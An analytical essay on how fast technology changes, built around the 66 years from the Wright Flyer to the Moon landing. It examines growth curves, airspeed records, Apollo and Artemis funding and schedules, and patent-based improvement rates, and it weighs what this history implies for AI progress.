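# From the Wright Flyer to the Moon in 66 years: how fast technology changes, how fast it seems to change, and what that implies for AI

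## The 66-year comparison and the meanings of "pace"

Technological change covers the invention of new techniques, their improvement, and their spread among potential users. Writers have argued for more than a century about how fast it happens and whether it is getting faster. A recurring example is the 66 years between the Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903 and the first walk on the Moon in 1969.

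Orville Wright's first flight, on 17 December 1903, covered 120 feet in 12 seconds, according to NASA's *120th Anniversary of the First Powered, Controlled Flight* (2023). The brothers made three more flights that day, the longest of which covered 852 feet, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal (2025). On 20 July 1969, Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Sea of Tranquility and stayed on the Moon for 21 hours and 36 minutes. NASA's *Apollo 11 Mission Overview* puts the whole trip at 953,054 miles and the television audience at an estimated 650 million people. The gap between the first flight and the landing is 65 years and seven months, usually rounded up to 66 years. The comparison dates from the landing itself, since Armstrong took a scrap of cloth and a piece of wood from the 1903 aircraft with him, according to an exhibit on Google Arts & Culture.

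Much of the comparison's effect comes from the length of a human life. A child of ten in 1903 turned 76 in 1969. In *Past Times* (1984), quoted in the blog post *Change Today And Tomorrow* (2021), the science-fiction writer Poul Anderson wrote that people find the 66 years extraordinary, "yet my mother was around for both of them." Neither Wright brother lived to see the Moon landing. Wilbur died in 1912 and Orville in 1948, according to the Reagan Library's *Piece of the Wright Flyer*. Space Daily's *The Wright brothers made the first powered flight in 1903* (2026) mentions this alongside the usual remark about a single lifetime.

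In Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023), Max Roser uses the comparison in a broader argument that technological change has accelerated continuously over the last millennia. His timeline starts with stone tools 3.4 million years ago and reaches the control of fire 2.4 million years later. Agriculture, writing and the wheel come several thousand years apart, and after 1800 the inventions are so close together that he has to stretch the scale to fit them in. His examples from this last period include the Wrights and the Moon landing. Roser also argues that intelligence is the main driver of innovation, and that if artificial intelligence (AI) systems come to supply it alongside people, change that now takes decades might happen within a year, possibly faster. He gives no probability of his own for this scenario, which he connects in an endnote to the writer Holden Karnofsky's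 idea of a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA.

Others have told the same story as a warning. In Natural History (2006), the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson recounts the Wrights, Sputnik and Apollo, and observes that experts had far too little confidence in the pace of technology before Sputnik and far too much after it. *The future seems to be arriving earlier*, an undated post on the discussion site KHub, draws both lessons from the 66 years. It says that progress can be extremely fast where motive and money are strong, but that predicting what follows is risky, because the Mars colony people expected never came.

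### Three claims

Writers use the comparison to support three claims: that technology can change enormously within a lifetime, that change is getting faster, and that AI will make it faster still. It supports some of these claims much better than others.

One good example is enough to show that change can be fast, and the 66 years from the Wright Flyer to the Moon landing provide one. Anyone who accepts the two dates must accept that a machine that barely leaves the ground need not still be a curiosity 66 years later.

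The 66 years from the Wright Flyer to the Moon can't by themselves show that change is getting faster, because two dates give only one interval and so one average pace. Showing acceleration takes at least two intervals, measured the same way. Roser bases his claim of acceleration on a long timeline and uses the 66 years only as an illustration. Whether such timelines can support the claim depends on who picks the events.

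The claim about AI also needs a mechanism, and Roser's is that AI would do the inventing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives figures for a similar idea. In what the paper itself calls a naive model, a roughly thousandfold increase in AI research effort produces more than a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. That is a speed-up of ten times or more, while Roser's "decades" in a year would mean at least twenty times. Neither figure comes from the history of flight. The mechanism could work or fail whether technological change has been slowing since 1969 or accelerating since the Stone Age. The flight comparison's effect is mostly psychological. It reasonably makes a reader less sure that an outlandish future is impossible, but it is not evidence about how much research AI can do.

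### Invention, improvement and diffusion

Pace, in the sense that can be checked against data, is how much a measure of technology changes per unit of time, so it can't be calculated until someone specifies the measure. Flight has at least three kinds of measure.

Invention is the first working example of a technology, and its pace is the number of such firsts in a decade. Improvement is the change in performance afterwards. An essay from the University of Houston tracks how long aeroplanes could stay in the air: 12 seconds in 1903, more than an hour five years later, over 24 hours for a German aircraft in 1914, and 33 hours for Charles Lindbergh's Atlantic crossing in 1927. Diffusion is the spread of a technology among its possible users, and here flight looks much slower. According to *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (2024), commercial aviation took half a century after 1903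 to become widely available, and four decades passed between Edison's demonstration of his light bulb in 1879 and most homes having the electricity to use one.

The 66-year comparison measures the time from one invention to another and leaves out diffusion, the spread of a technology to its users. Air travel had reached a large public by 1969, but only 12 people have ever walked on the Moon, all of them NASA astronauts (AP, 2026). The comparison therefore doesn't show how soon a new technology will change ordinary lives.

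It also leaves out effort. Tyson points out that the Wrights paid for their aeroplane out of a bicycle business and built the wings with tools they already owned, while he counts 10,000 engineers and $100 billion behind the first moonwalkers. A field can maintain or increase its progress per year by adding people and money while its progress per researcher falls.

### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

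Acceleration means a rise in pace. The word is ambiguous because pace can be measured as an amount (five more miles per hour each year) or a percentage (five per cent more each year). Three textbook patterns of growth show the difference.

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, so the doubling time stays fixed. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. The table starts all three at 1. The linear series gains 1 every eight years, the exponential series doubles every eight years, and the hyperbolic series takes 16 years to double the first time, then 8, then 4, then 2.

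| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 24 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 28 | 4.5 | 11.3 | 8 |
| 30 | 4.75 | 13.5 | 16 |
| 32 | 5 | 16 | no finite value |

In the exponential column, the gains over successive eight-year periods are 1, 2, 4 and 8, so growth accelerates in absolute terms while the percentage rate stays at about 9% a year. Someone who says this growth is accelerating and someone who says it is steady are both right, because they are using different measures. Many disagreements about whether technology is "speeding up" come from this difference. The linear column is ambiguous too, since its absolute pace is constant but its percentage rate falls in every period.

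The hyperbolic column follows the formula 32 / (32 − t), where t is the year. Its percentage growth rate is proportional to the level already reached, so each gain raises the rate of the next one, and the formula has no finite value at year 32. No physical quantity can become infinite, so a hyperbolic trend has to break before that year. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, a 2006 paper by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, arranges the main developments of human history in the same shape, at intervals that halve each time, measured in 80-year lifetimes. Hyperbolic growth is hard to recognise early. In the table it is the slowest of the three for the first 16 years and passes the exponential series only shortly before the end.

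Single technologies seldom follow any of these patterns for long. They usually follow an S-curve, which starts slowly, rises quickly and then levels off near a ceiling. The simplest version is the logistic curve. Its percentage growth rate falls from the start, in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached, while its absolute pace rises until the halfway mark. Early on, the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. This matters for forecasting, because the data that would tell the two apart arrive only once the curve has begun to level off.

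How fast flight times improved depends heavily on which of these definitions we use. The longest flight doubled about every seven months from 1903 to 1908, and about every sixteen months from 1908 to 1914. In percentage terms, progress slowed to less than half its earlier rate, even though the hours gained per year rose almost twentyfold, from roughly 0.2 to nearly 4. Lindbergh's 33-hour flight, 13 years later, was only nine hours longer. That small gain may not mark the top of an S-curve, although it looks like one, because Lindbergh was trying to reach Paris, not to stay up as long as he could. The University of Houston essay itself says that the real drive was for distance.

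### Where the count starts and stops

The 66-year figure counts from 1903, which marks the beginning of flight only under a definition with several qualifiers. The National Air and Space Museum's *1903 Wright Flyer* describes the machine as the first powered, heavier-than-air aircraft to achieve controlled, sustained flight with a pilot aboard. Without "heavier-than-air", the French engineer Henri Giffard has a claim to the first such flight, made half a century earlier in a hydrogen airship with a three-horsepower steam engine. Winters, in *Record-Breaking Aircraft That Were Lighter than Air*, calls it the first powered flight. If "powered" is dropped too, the count goes back to the balloons of 1783, the year from which Wall (2026), in *Human flight was still 7 years away in 1776*, dates human flight.

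The comparison could just as reasonably start later. Apollo 11 went to the Moon on a liquid-fuelled rocket, and Robert Goddard launched the first of those from a farm in Massachusetts on 16 March 1926. Goddard's rocket flew for 2.5 seconds and reached 41 feet, according to NASA's *Celebrating 100 Years Since Goddard's Breakthrough Moment in Modern Rocketry* (2026). The comparison could also start with the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, which the Soviet Union launched on 4 October 1957 (NASA, *65 Years Ago*, 2022).

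| Starting point | Year | Years to the Moon landing |
|---|---|---|
| First human balloon flight | 1783 | 186 |
| Giffard's steam airship | 1852 | 117 |
| Wright Flyer | 1903 | 66 |
| Goddard's liquid-fuelled rocket | 1926 | 43 |
| Sputnik | 1957 | 12 |

All of these are defensible, and the longest is more than fifteen times the shortest. Choosing among the dates is hard, though the dates themselves are well established. Winters, *The First Powered Airship* and Monash University's *Jules Henri Giffard* all put Giffard's flight on 24 September 1852, though they disagree on his speed (about 6 miles per hour in one account, 3 in another).

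Adding a measure of performance does not settle the choice. Giffard flew about 17 miles, more than a hundred times as far as the Wrights' best flight on their first day, so by distance the field went backwards between 1852 and 1903. But he could not make headway against the wind and managed only slow circles. The Wrights added control. Measured by distance, going from the 120 feet of the Wrights' first flight to Apollo 11's 953,054 miles takes about 25 doublings, one every 2.6 years. Starting from Giffard's 17 miles, it takes fewer than 16, one every 7.4 years. Sputnik, which circled the Earth every 90 minutes, passed Apollo 11's total mileage within three days. By that measure there was no progress from 1957 to 1969, even though people travelled to the Moon, landed and came back in that time.

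The Flyer and the Moon landing also may not belong to one path of development. Someone in 1903 who projected the Flyer's performance forward would have been projecting the wrong machine, because reaching the Moon took a rocket. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Melanie Mitchell, 2021) repeats the engineer Stuart Dreyfus's joke that early claims of progress in AI were like saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks compares human-level intelligence to the Moon and writes that "we are not going to fly there on winged aircraft." He adds that two hundred years ago nobody could have argued convincingly either way about whether chemical rockets would reach the Moon, because the relevant chemistry and physics were still unknown.

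A defender of the comparison could reasonably reply that it is about what people could do rather than about one machine, and that fields often keep advancing because a new technology takes over when an old one levels off. This supports the claim that change can be fast, but it makes extrapolation harder, because nobody can see the next technology in the earlier curve.

The end date is also a choice. In AIN's *Aviation's Astonishing Leap* (2013), Jeff Burger noted that another 66 years after the Moon landing would end in 2035, and asked whether humanity would by then have made a leap as big as the one from Kitty Hawk to the Moon. He hoped so, but did not think it had yet. According to AP, NASA's next crewed Moon landing is possible in 2028 at the earliest, so most of that second span will have passed before people land on the Moon again.

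### What different kinds of evidence can measure

Longer data series reveal more than a single pair of dates, but each kind measures only part of what people mean by pace. Performance records, such as the top speed of aircraft or the price of a unit of computing, measure improvement and are the best data for telling a constant percentage rate from a rising one. Timelines and counts of patents and scientific papers measure invention, but they depend on somebody's decision about what deserves an entry. Economists use total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain, to measure the combined effect of new techniques on production, though a Moon landing hardly affects it. Adoption data, such as the share of households with electricity in each year, measure diffusion.

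Surveys and experiments show how fast people think technology is changing, which can differ greatly from any of the measured rates. Old forecasts are useful because they commit to a date, so later readers can check whether the forecasters expected too much or too little. Even a complete set of such records would not be enough to assess the claim about AI without a model of how research effort turns into progress.

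## Aviation and spaceflight records before and after 1969

Airspeed is a good measure for checking whether technological progress sped up, because officials have certified records since 1906 and the measure has stayed the same. *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, covers the official records from 1903 to 1976. The study is part of the group's search through many technologies for discontinuities, which are sudden advances that equal many years of progress at the earlier rate. The researchers took their data from a public list that they had not verified, and they understood it to cover all crewed aircraft able to take off under their own power.

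AI Impacts assumes linear progress. It calculates the speed record's average yearly gain, then converts each new record into years of progress at that rate. Up to August 1955, when the record stood at 822 mph, the average gain was 16 mph a year. In March 1956 Peter Twiss flew the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, at 1,132 mph. At the earlier rate, that 310 mph increase would have taken a little over 19 years, but it took less than seven months. AI Impacts therefore counts it as a 19-year discontinuity, the only one in the series above its ten-year threshold. From then until 1965, by its figures, the record rose by an average of 129 mph a year, about eight times the earlier rate.

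The figure of 129 mph a year fits the data only if the count starts from the 1955 record, so it includes the Delta 2's own increase. Counting from the Delta 2's 1,132 mph to the 2,070 mph that a Lockheed YF-12A reached in May 1965 gives about 103 mph a year, still more than six times the earlier rate.

Counting only official records also accounts for part of the 1956 jump. Chuck Yeager flew the Bell X-1, a rocket plane, at 891 mph in November 1947, but the flight was secret and never became an official record. The official record did not pass that speed until the Delta 2 flew more than eight years later.

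### Miles per hour and percentages

The table lists seven official speed records and the average gain since the previous row, both in miles per hour and as a compound percentage, to show whether the acceleration appears on both scales. It starts in 1906, with the first officially recognised record, because the usual figure for the Wrights' 1903 flight, about 7 mph, is a ground speed into a strong wind.

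| Date | Aircraft | Record (mph) | Gain per year (mph) | Gain per year (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | 26 | – | – |
| September 1913 | Deperdussin Monocoque | 127 | 15 | 26 |
| November 1923 | Curtiss R2C-1 | 267 | 14 | 7.7 |
| April 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | 469 | 13 | 3.7 |
| August 1955 | F-100C Super Sabre | 822 | 22 | 3.5 |
| May 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | 2,070 | 129 | 10 |
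| July 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | 2,193 | 11 | 0.5 |

Measured in miles per hour, the speed record rose at a nearly constant pace for three decades. That pace increased somewhat after 1939 and almost sixfold after 1955, then fell sharply. In percentage terms, the record rose fastest at the beginning, growing fivefold in under seven years. Percentage growth then slowed in every period until 1955. It recovered to 10% a year in the jet decade, less than half the initial rate.

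The speed record rose faster in 1955–65 than in the decades just before, in both miles per hour and percentage terms. Compared with the whole period from 1906 to 1955, the average annual gain in miles per hour was eight times as large, but percentage growth was only about a third higher than the earlier average of 7.4% a year. Even that increase disappears if the Delta 2's jump is excluded, since growth from March 1956 to May 1965 averaged 6.8% a year.

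The 19-year discontinuity shrinks in the same way. Going from 822 to 1,132 mph takes about four and a half years at 7.4% annual growth, and a little over nine at the 3.5% rate of the years after 1939. Neither would pass AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The linear method was still a reasonable choice, because yearly gains between 13 and 22 mph fit a straight line much better than a constant percentage. But the eightfold acceleration depends heavily on the choice of scale, which matters when it is quoted as evidence about technology in general.

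### Fifty years without a new record

Eldon Joersz and George Morgan set the last of these records on 28 July 1976, in an SR-71 Blackbird spy plane. The record turned 50 in July 2026 and still stands for crewed aircraft with air-breathing engines, which burn fuel with oxygen from the atmosphere. According to Air Force Materiel Command, the attempt was meant to celebrate the bicentennial of the United States. Joersz says the crew never gave much thought to how long the record would last.

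The levelling off began before 1976. The YF-12A of 1965 and the SR-71 belong to the same family of Lockheed aircraft, designed around 1960. The last row of the table shows when the Air Force decided to test the limits of an existing aeroplane.

Other kinds of crewed flight peaked at about the same time. *Aircraft Speed Records* lists 4,520 mph for the X-15 rocket plane in October 1967 and about 24,790 mph for the Apollo 10 capsule re-entering the atmosphere in May 1969. The Apollo figure is a poor measure of engine performance, because anything that falls back to Earth from the Moon arrives at roughly that speed.

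An SR-71 may fly again. NASA took one of its Blackbirds off display in 2026, 27 years after the type's last flight (D'Urso and Cenciotti, 2026, *Is An SR-71 Blackbird Returning to Flight 27 Years Later?*). With new engines, the airframe could exceed its known top speed, according to *Could NASA's SR-71 Blackbird Be Modified To Reach Mach 4?* (Altman, Newdick and Rogoway, 2026). In the 1990s the NASA engineer Tim Conners calculated that a modified Blackbird might reach about 4,280 km/h (2,660 mph), according to *Enquanto avião comercial voa a 800 km/h*, a news report in Brazil's Correio do Estado. That would beat the 1976 record by 21%, or 0.4% a year over fifty years, and the aircraft would still be a 1960s design.

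### Why speeds levelled off

Airliner speeds also rose for decades and then stopped rising. In Idle Words' *Web Design* (2014), a talk to designers, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski imagines telling a Boeing engineer in 1965 what air travel would be like fifty years later. When the engineer was a boy in the 1920s, a Junkers G-24 carried 14 passengers at 170 km/h. The DC-3 of the 1930s flew at 333 km/h, the Stratocruiser of the 1940s at 480 km/h, and the Boeing 707 of the 1950s at nearly 1,000 km/h. Speeds had grown by a little over 5% a year. At that rate, airliners in 2014 would have flown at about 20,000 km/h. Instead, the new Boeing 787 flew slightly slower than the 707 and looked much like it.

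At a given height, drag rises roughly with the square of speed, so flying twice as fast takes about four times the force and, because power is force multiplied by speed, about eight times the power. Aircraft can avoid much of this drag by climbing into thinner air. Near the speed of sound, however, air can't move out of the way fast enough and piles up into shock waves, which cause another kind of drag. At cruising speed, a Boeing 747 got about 17 units of lift for every unit of drag, while Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, got about seven at twice the speed of sound.

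Heat comes next. When fast air hits the nose of an aircraft and stops, its energy of motion turns into heat. Engineers estimate the resulting temperature by multiplying the temperature of the surrounding air, in kelvin, by 1 + 0.2M². M is the Mach number, the aircraft's speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. At cruising height the air is at about 217 kelvin, or −56°C. The formula then gives:

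- −25°C at Mach 0.85, the speed of a modern long-haul airliner
- about 117°C at Mach 2, the speed of Concorde
- about 417°C at Mach 3.3, the speed of the SR-71's record

Ordinary aluminium alloys soften above 150°C, according to *Nejslavnější americký špionážní letoun by bez pomoci Moskvy nikdy nevzlétl*, an article on the Czech news portal Centrum.cz. By the formula, that temperature limits an aluminium aeroplane to about Mach 2.2. Concorde flew just below that speed. To fly much faster, Lockheed had to build 93% of the SR-71's airframe from titanium, which is expensive and hard to machine. According to the same article, the SR-71 grew five to ten centimetres longer in flight as it heated up. Its panels fitted tightly only when hot, so fuel dripped from the tanks on the ground, and the crew took off with the tanks partly full and refuelled in the air. This was acceptable for a government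 spy plane but would hardly be practical for scheduled airline flights.

The physics of supersonic flight made Concorde expensive to fuel. It carried about 100 passengers across the Atlantic and burned at least as much fuel as a 747 carrying about four times as many. It entered service in 1976, a little over two years after oil prices roughly quadrupled.

Noise was another problem for supersonic aircraft. An aircraft flying faster than sound drags a shock wave along the ground, which people hear as a boom. Cegłowski recounts that the US Air Force flew supersonic over Oklahoma City for six months to test whether people minded the booms, and found that they did. In 1973 the United States barred civil aircraft from flying supersonic over land, which left Concorde with little more than ocean routes. People also feared that the exhaust would damage the ozone layer.

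All of this would have mattered less if passengers had badly wanted the extra speed. London to New York is about 3,450 miles. Ignoring stops, a DC-3 would take nearly 17 hours to fly it, a 707 about six and Concorde about two and a half. The 707 was about 400 mph faster than the DC-3 and saved some 11 hours. Concorde was about 750 mph faster than the 707 but saved only about three more, and it didn't shorten the trips to and from airports. Each further gain in speed saves less time and costs more. Cegłowski argues that subsonic jets were good enough because they already let people reach almost anywhere in the world within a day.

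The records for crossing the Atlantic fit this explanation. In a separate study, AI Impacts found discontinuities of 19 years for Concorde in 1973 and 21 years for the SR-71 in 1974, so speeds on that route were still rising in large jumps at the time of the oil crisis. But AI Impacts also noticed that the fastest subsonic airliner crossing, in 1979, used an aircraft built in 1965, and that the captain seemed to have decided on the attempt shortly beforehand. Someone could have set that record years earlier, though few people were trying after 1969.

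In Cegłowski's account, Boeing assigned its best engineers to the 2707, a supersonic airliner meant to fly at almost three times the speed of sound, and left the 747 to its second team. Boeing expected the 747 to carry passengers for a few years and then become a freighter, so it gave the plane a hump that makes loading cargo easier. Congress stopped funding the 2707 in 1971, before a prototype had flown, and the 747 went on to carry passengers for more than half a century.

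### What went on improving

Although airliners stopped getting faster, they continued to improve in other ways after 1969. Adjusted for inflation and excluding baggage fees, American fares per mile fell by roughly half between the late 1970s and the mid-2010s, or about 2% a year. New airliners burned about 45% less fuel per passenger-mile in 2014 than in 1968, a fall of about 1.3% a year.

Safety improved much faster. Worldwide, about one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings in the ten years from 1968; in 2018–22, about one died for every 13.7 million. Boardings per death therefore grew by about 8% a year for nearly half a century, slightly faster than record airspeed had grown between 1906 and 1955, so by this measure aviation did not plateau.

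A flight on a 787 takes as long as one on a 707 did, but it costs passengers less, burns much less fuel per passenger and carries a small fraction of the risk. These gains are less visible than a doubling of speed, so they are easy to underrate, and the 66-year comparison leaves them out.

The cost of reaching orbit rose sharply before it fell. In 2021 dollars, the Saturn V rocket that launched the Apollo missions put a kilogram into low orbit for around $5,000. The Space Shuttle, which flew from 1981 to 2011 and was supposed to make launches cheap, cost around $65,000 per kilogram. It took about four decades to beat the Saturn V, when SpaceX's partly reusable Falcon 9 brought the figure down to about $2,600 in the 2010s, roughly half the Saturn V's. The comparison is rough, since the Falcon 9 figure is a list price for a full rocket, while the Shuttle figure spreads the cost of a whole programme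 over its flights.

Launch costs have not fallen similarly for NASA's current Moon rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS). NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wants to launch it more often, partly to shed its reputation for costing $4 billion a flight, according to *NASA отказалось от второй стартовой платформы SLS и меняет ракету ради запусков* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site. The rocket can lift about 95 tonnes to low orbit, so $4 billion comes to about $42,000 a kilogram. This is an unflattering measure for a rocket meant to send crews to the Moon, but the figure is much closer to the Shuttle's than to the Falcon 9's.

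### What paid for the Moon landing

Unlike airliners, Apollo did not have to cover its costs. The US government funded it, mainly to beat the Soviet Union. NASA's share of federal spending peaked at about 4.4% in 1966. A little over half of NASA's money went to Apollo, so the Moon programme received roughly 2.5% of federal spending.

NASA's share of federal spending peaked in 1966, three years before the Moon landing. By July 1969 NASA had built most of what it needed, and its budget was already falling. In 1970 it cancelled three of the planned landings, and the last crew to land on the Moon came home in December 1972. NASA's share of federal spending was about 1% by 1975 and about 0.4% in the mid-2020s. The federal government now spends around $7 trillion a year, of which NASA gets about $25 billion. At its 1966 share, it would get about $300 billion.

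Progress was fastest from Sputnik to the Moon landing, the final stretch of the 66 years, when funding was also by far the highest. When the funding ends, so does the apparent trend, even if engineers know as much as they did before. Anyone extrapolating in 1969 therefore needed to forecast congressional funding as well as rocket technology.

### Artemis in late 2026

Artemis II, the second mission in NASA's Artemis programme to return people to the Moon, flew four astronauts round the Moon in April 2026 without landing. They travelled farther from Earth than any earlier crew, breaking the record Apollo 13 had held since 1970, according to Next Wave Wire's *NASA Alters Course in Moon Push* (2026).

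The target date for the landing has slipped from 2024 to 2025, 2026 and then mid-2027, according to IFLScience, and is now 2028. On 27 February 2026 Isaacman changed the plan again, moving the landing from Artemis III to Artemis IV. Artemis III became a rehearsal in Earth orbit, according to *NASA Shares Early Planning for Artemis III* (2026).

NASA (2026) describes the rehearsal as a 14-day flight in 2027 with three spacecraft on three different rockets. The crew will travel in the Orion capsule and dock with test versions of two competing landers. They will spend about two days checking Blue Origin's Blue Moon from the inside. They will stay docked with SpaceX's Starship for up to two hours but will not go aboard.

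The landers are the main reason for the delay. SpaceX won its contract in 2021 with a target of 2024. Both designs have to take on very cold propellant in orbit, which nobody had demonstrated by May 2026. According to leaked SpaceX documents mentioned by IFLScience, the company would be ready to land in September 2028 at the earliest.

On 23 October 2026 NASA's leaders confirmed the plan for a 2027 test and a 2028 Moon landing (NASA, 2026). They will choose between the landers only when testing shows an obvious choice, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026). A day earlier, *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026) reported that NASA's own safety advisers would recommend re-examining the landing mission. Outside experts also doubt the date, according to Geo News' *NASA Artemis III explained*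 (2026), and China aims to land its own astronauts by 2030.

Infobae's *El jefe de la NASA detalló la nueva estrategia* (2026) reports that Isaacman told an interviewer he cares less for now about whether the landers are ready than about launching big rockets at least once a year. That priority is sensible, because teams that launch often keep their skills. Apollo flew four crews in the nine months up to and including the Moon landing, not counting Apollo 7's test in Earth orbit just before them.

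Measured from the political decision, the United States would take only slightly longer to reach the Moon with Artemis than it did with Apollo. Apollo took a little over eight years from President Kennedy's speech in May 1961. The government set the first Artemis target in 2019, so a landing in 2028 would take about nine years, on less than a tenth of Apollo-era NASA's share of federal spending. Counting from 2019 understates the time Artemis needed, since work on Orion goes back to 2006. Even so, nobody was funding a Moon landing for most of the 56 years between Apollo 17 and a 2028 landing.

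### Cegłowski's argument about computing

Cegłowski told the story of the Boeing engineer to make a prediction about computers. In 2014 computing was about fifty years into exponential growth, as aviation had been in the 1960s, and he expected it to level off for the same three reasons: rising costs, unwelcome side effects and products already being good enough. He said the internet of 2060 would look recognisably the same as the internet of 2014.

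His evidence came from hardware. Processor speeds had risen steadily until about 2005, when Intel was working on a 7 GHz chip that gave off 150 watts of heat. Intel then switched to putting several slower processors, or cores, on each chip, and programmers had to divide their programs' work among the cores to benefit. Customers were meanwhile moving from desktops to laptops and phones, which had weaker processors and less storage, and they didn't mind. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every year or two, still held, but each doubling also raised the cost of production. He said that Intel could probably build a 20 GHz processor, just as Boeing could build a Mach 3 airliner, but that neither company would do so.

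Much of this has held up. A decade after the talk, the fastest desktop processors ran at about 6 GHz. Cegłowski mentioned a new 8-terabyte hard disk, and the largest disks reached about 36 terabytes in 2025. That is growth of around 15% a year, whereas he remembered disks improving faster than Moore's law. People still use email, web browsers and keyboards. His prediction is for 2060, which is still 34 years away, but so far someone from 2014 would have little trouble using the web.

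He was wrong about AI. He told his audience that people who did serious work in the field would say progress was "slow and linear", and he gave a simulated worm with 302 neurons as the state of the art in simulating intelligence. Large language models now write working software and solve research-level mathematics problems. The worm was a poor guide because it came from a different line of research, which tries to copy a brain cell by cell. There was already evidence for another approach, neural networks that learn from data. In 2012 such a network, trained on two graphics processors, had won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

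He treated the move to many slower processor cores as the end of easy progress, because ordinary programs can't use them well. Neural networks can, since their calculations are largely multiplications that chips can do at the same time. He also said that the industry was turning away from very high performance because most people didn't need it. That was true of people with laptops, but AI companies do need it and buy processors by the hundred thousand.

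A defender of Cegłowski could answer that his engineer was also right about aviation for sixty years, and that the AI boom has only delayed the plateau. Cegłowski's three causes are useful for testing this argument.

"Good enough" is the weakest of them when applied to AI. A faster airliner does the same job in less time, and the time it can save is limited, but a more capable AI model can do work that earlier models could not do at all, so the benefit need not shrink with each step. The benefit may well have shrunk already for drafting routine emails, and people who want only that will prefer a cheaper model to a better one.

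Side effects could matter more. Concorde worked as its designers intended, but objections to its sonic boom alone closed most of the world's profitable routes to it. A public that disliked AI's effects enough could similarly restrict its use, however capable the models were.

Of the causes of the slowdown in aviation and spaceflight, rising cost applies best to AI. Companies have increased their spending on AI much faster than the economy has grown, and they can't do so indefinitely. NASA's share of the federal budget started to fall before the first Moon landing. If progress in AI depends on ever larger spending, it will slow when the spending levels off, unless AI systems make AI research much cheaper, which faster aeroplanes never did for aeronautical research.

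## Rates of improvement across technologies, including AI

Aircraft speeds, fares and launch costs are measured in different units, so their histories are hard to compare. Researchers who study technological change therefore reduce each history to a single number, its rate of improvement. They plot the logarithm of a performance measure against time and find the slope. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, and an upward bend means that the percentage rate is rising.

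Hard disks, for example, have grown from 8 to about 36 terabytes in the 11 years since Cegłowski's talk. The natural logarithm of their capacity rose by 1.50, from 2.08 to 3.58, which is a slope of 0.137 a year. A slope of k multiplies performance by e^k each year, so capacity grew by about 15% a year. The doubling time is 0.693 divided by the slope, or just over five years. Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, has a slope of 0.35, or growth of 41% a year. Gordon Moore first predicted a doubling every year, in 1965, and changed it to every two years in 1975.

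Before fitting a trend line, researchers usually divide performance by volume, weight or cost, because otherwise a bigger machine would count as a better one. Many also plot only the machines that set records. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues did so in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011) because historical data are patchy, and it is much easier to find the best machine of a period than to find every machine.

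### What patents predict

Measuring a technology's rate of improvement directly takes decades of data, which nobody has collected for most technologies. By 2020 researchers had reliable measurements for only about 30 technologies, which covered less than 15% of US patents. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) reports measured rates from 3% to 65% a year. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) uses patents to estimate the rates for nearly all other technologies.

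The MIT group started with 5.1 million US patents from 1976 to 2015. Examiners file each patent under two classification systems, one American and one international. The group treated the overlap between an American class and an international class as one technology, reasoning that patents in both share a function and a body of knowledge. Keeping only overlaps with at least 100 patents left 1,757 technologies, which together contain 97% of the patents.

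They then calculated each patent's centrality in the citation network, which is how often it lies on a chain of citations connecting other patents. The score is corrected for the patent's age and field and runs from 0 to 1. Across the 30 measured technologies, a close variant of the average score had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the measured rate. Leaving out a statistical correction, their fitted formula for the yearly rate is exp(6.22X − 4.97), where X is a technology's average centrality. At X = 0.5 it gives about 15% a year, and each additional 0.1 multiplies the rate by 1.9. The likely reason is that a technology connected to many others benefits more from advances elsewhere.

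The table lists some of their estimates. The doubling times treat each estimate as a slope.

| Technology | Estimated rate (% a year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Network management, client-server software | 228.8 | 4 months |
| E-commerce | 122.8 | 7 months |
| Semiconductor devices | 42.6 | 1.6 years |
| Internal combustion engines | 14.0 | 5 years |
| Batteries and fuel cells | 13.3 | 5 years |
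| Electric motors | 8.8 | 8 years |
| Pharmaceuticals | 7.1 | 10 years |
| Candles | 2.8 | 25 years |
| Hair removal and wrinkle treatment | 1.9 | 36 years |

Most technologies improve slowly. The average estimate is 19% a year, but a few very fast fields raise it, and more than 60% of the technologies are below 12.5%. Only 201 of the 1,757, about a ninth, exceed the group's estimate of 36.5% for integrated chips, so Moore's law is a poor guide to technology in general. More than half of those 201 are in computing and communications, a category that contains a tenth of all the technologies.

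Estimates at the top of the ranking are less reliable than those in the middle. The highest directly measured rate was 65% a year, so every estimate above 100% extrapolates the formula well beyond its data. The 20 fastest technologies all involve software, and Singh and his co-authors acknowledge that researchers have rarely measured software performance over long periods. The ranking also changed between versions. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* lists a system for exchanging information across several channels as the fastest technology, at 216%.

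The units are also a problem, because the group defines its rate as a slope but reports it as a yearly percentage. This makes no difference for candles, but for the fastest technology, a slope of 2.288 would mean improving almost tenfold a year, while growth of 228.8% would mean improving a little more than threefold.

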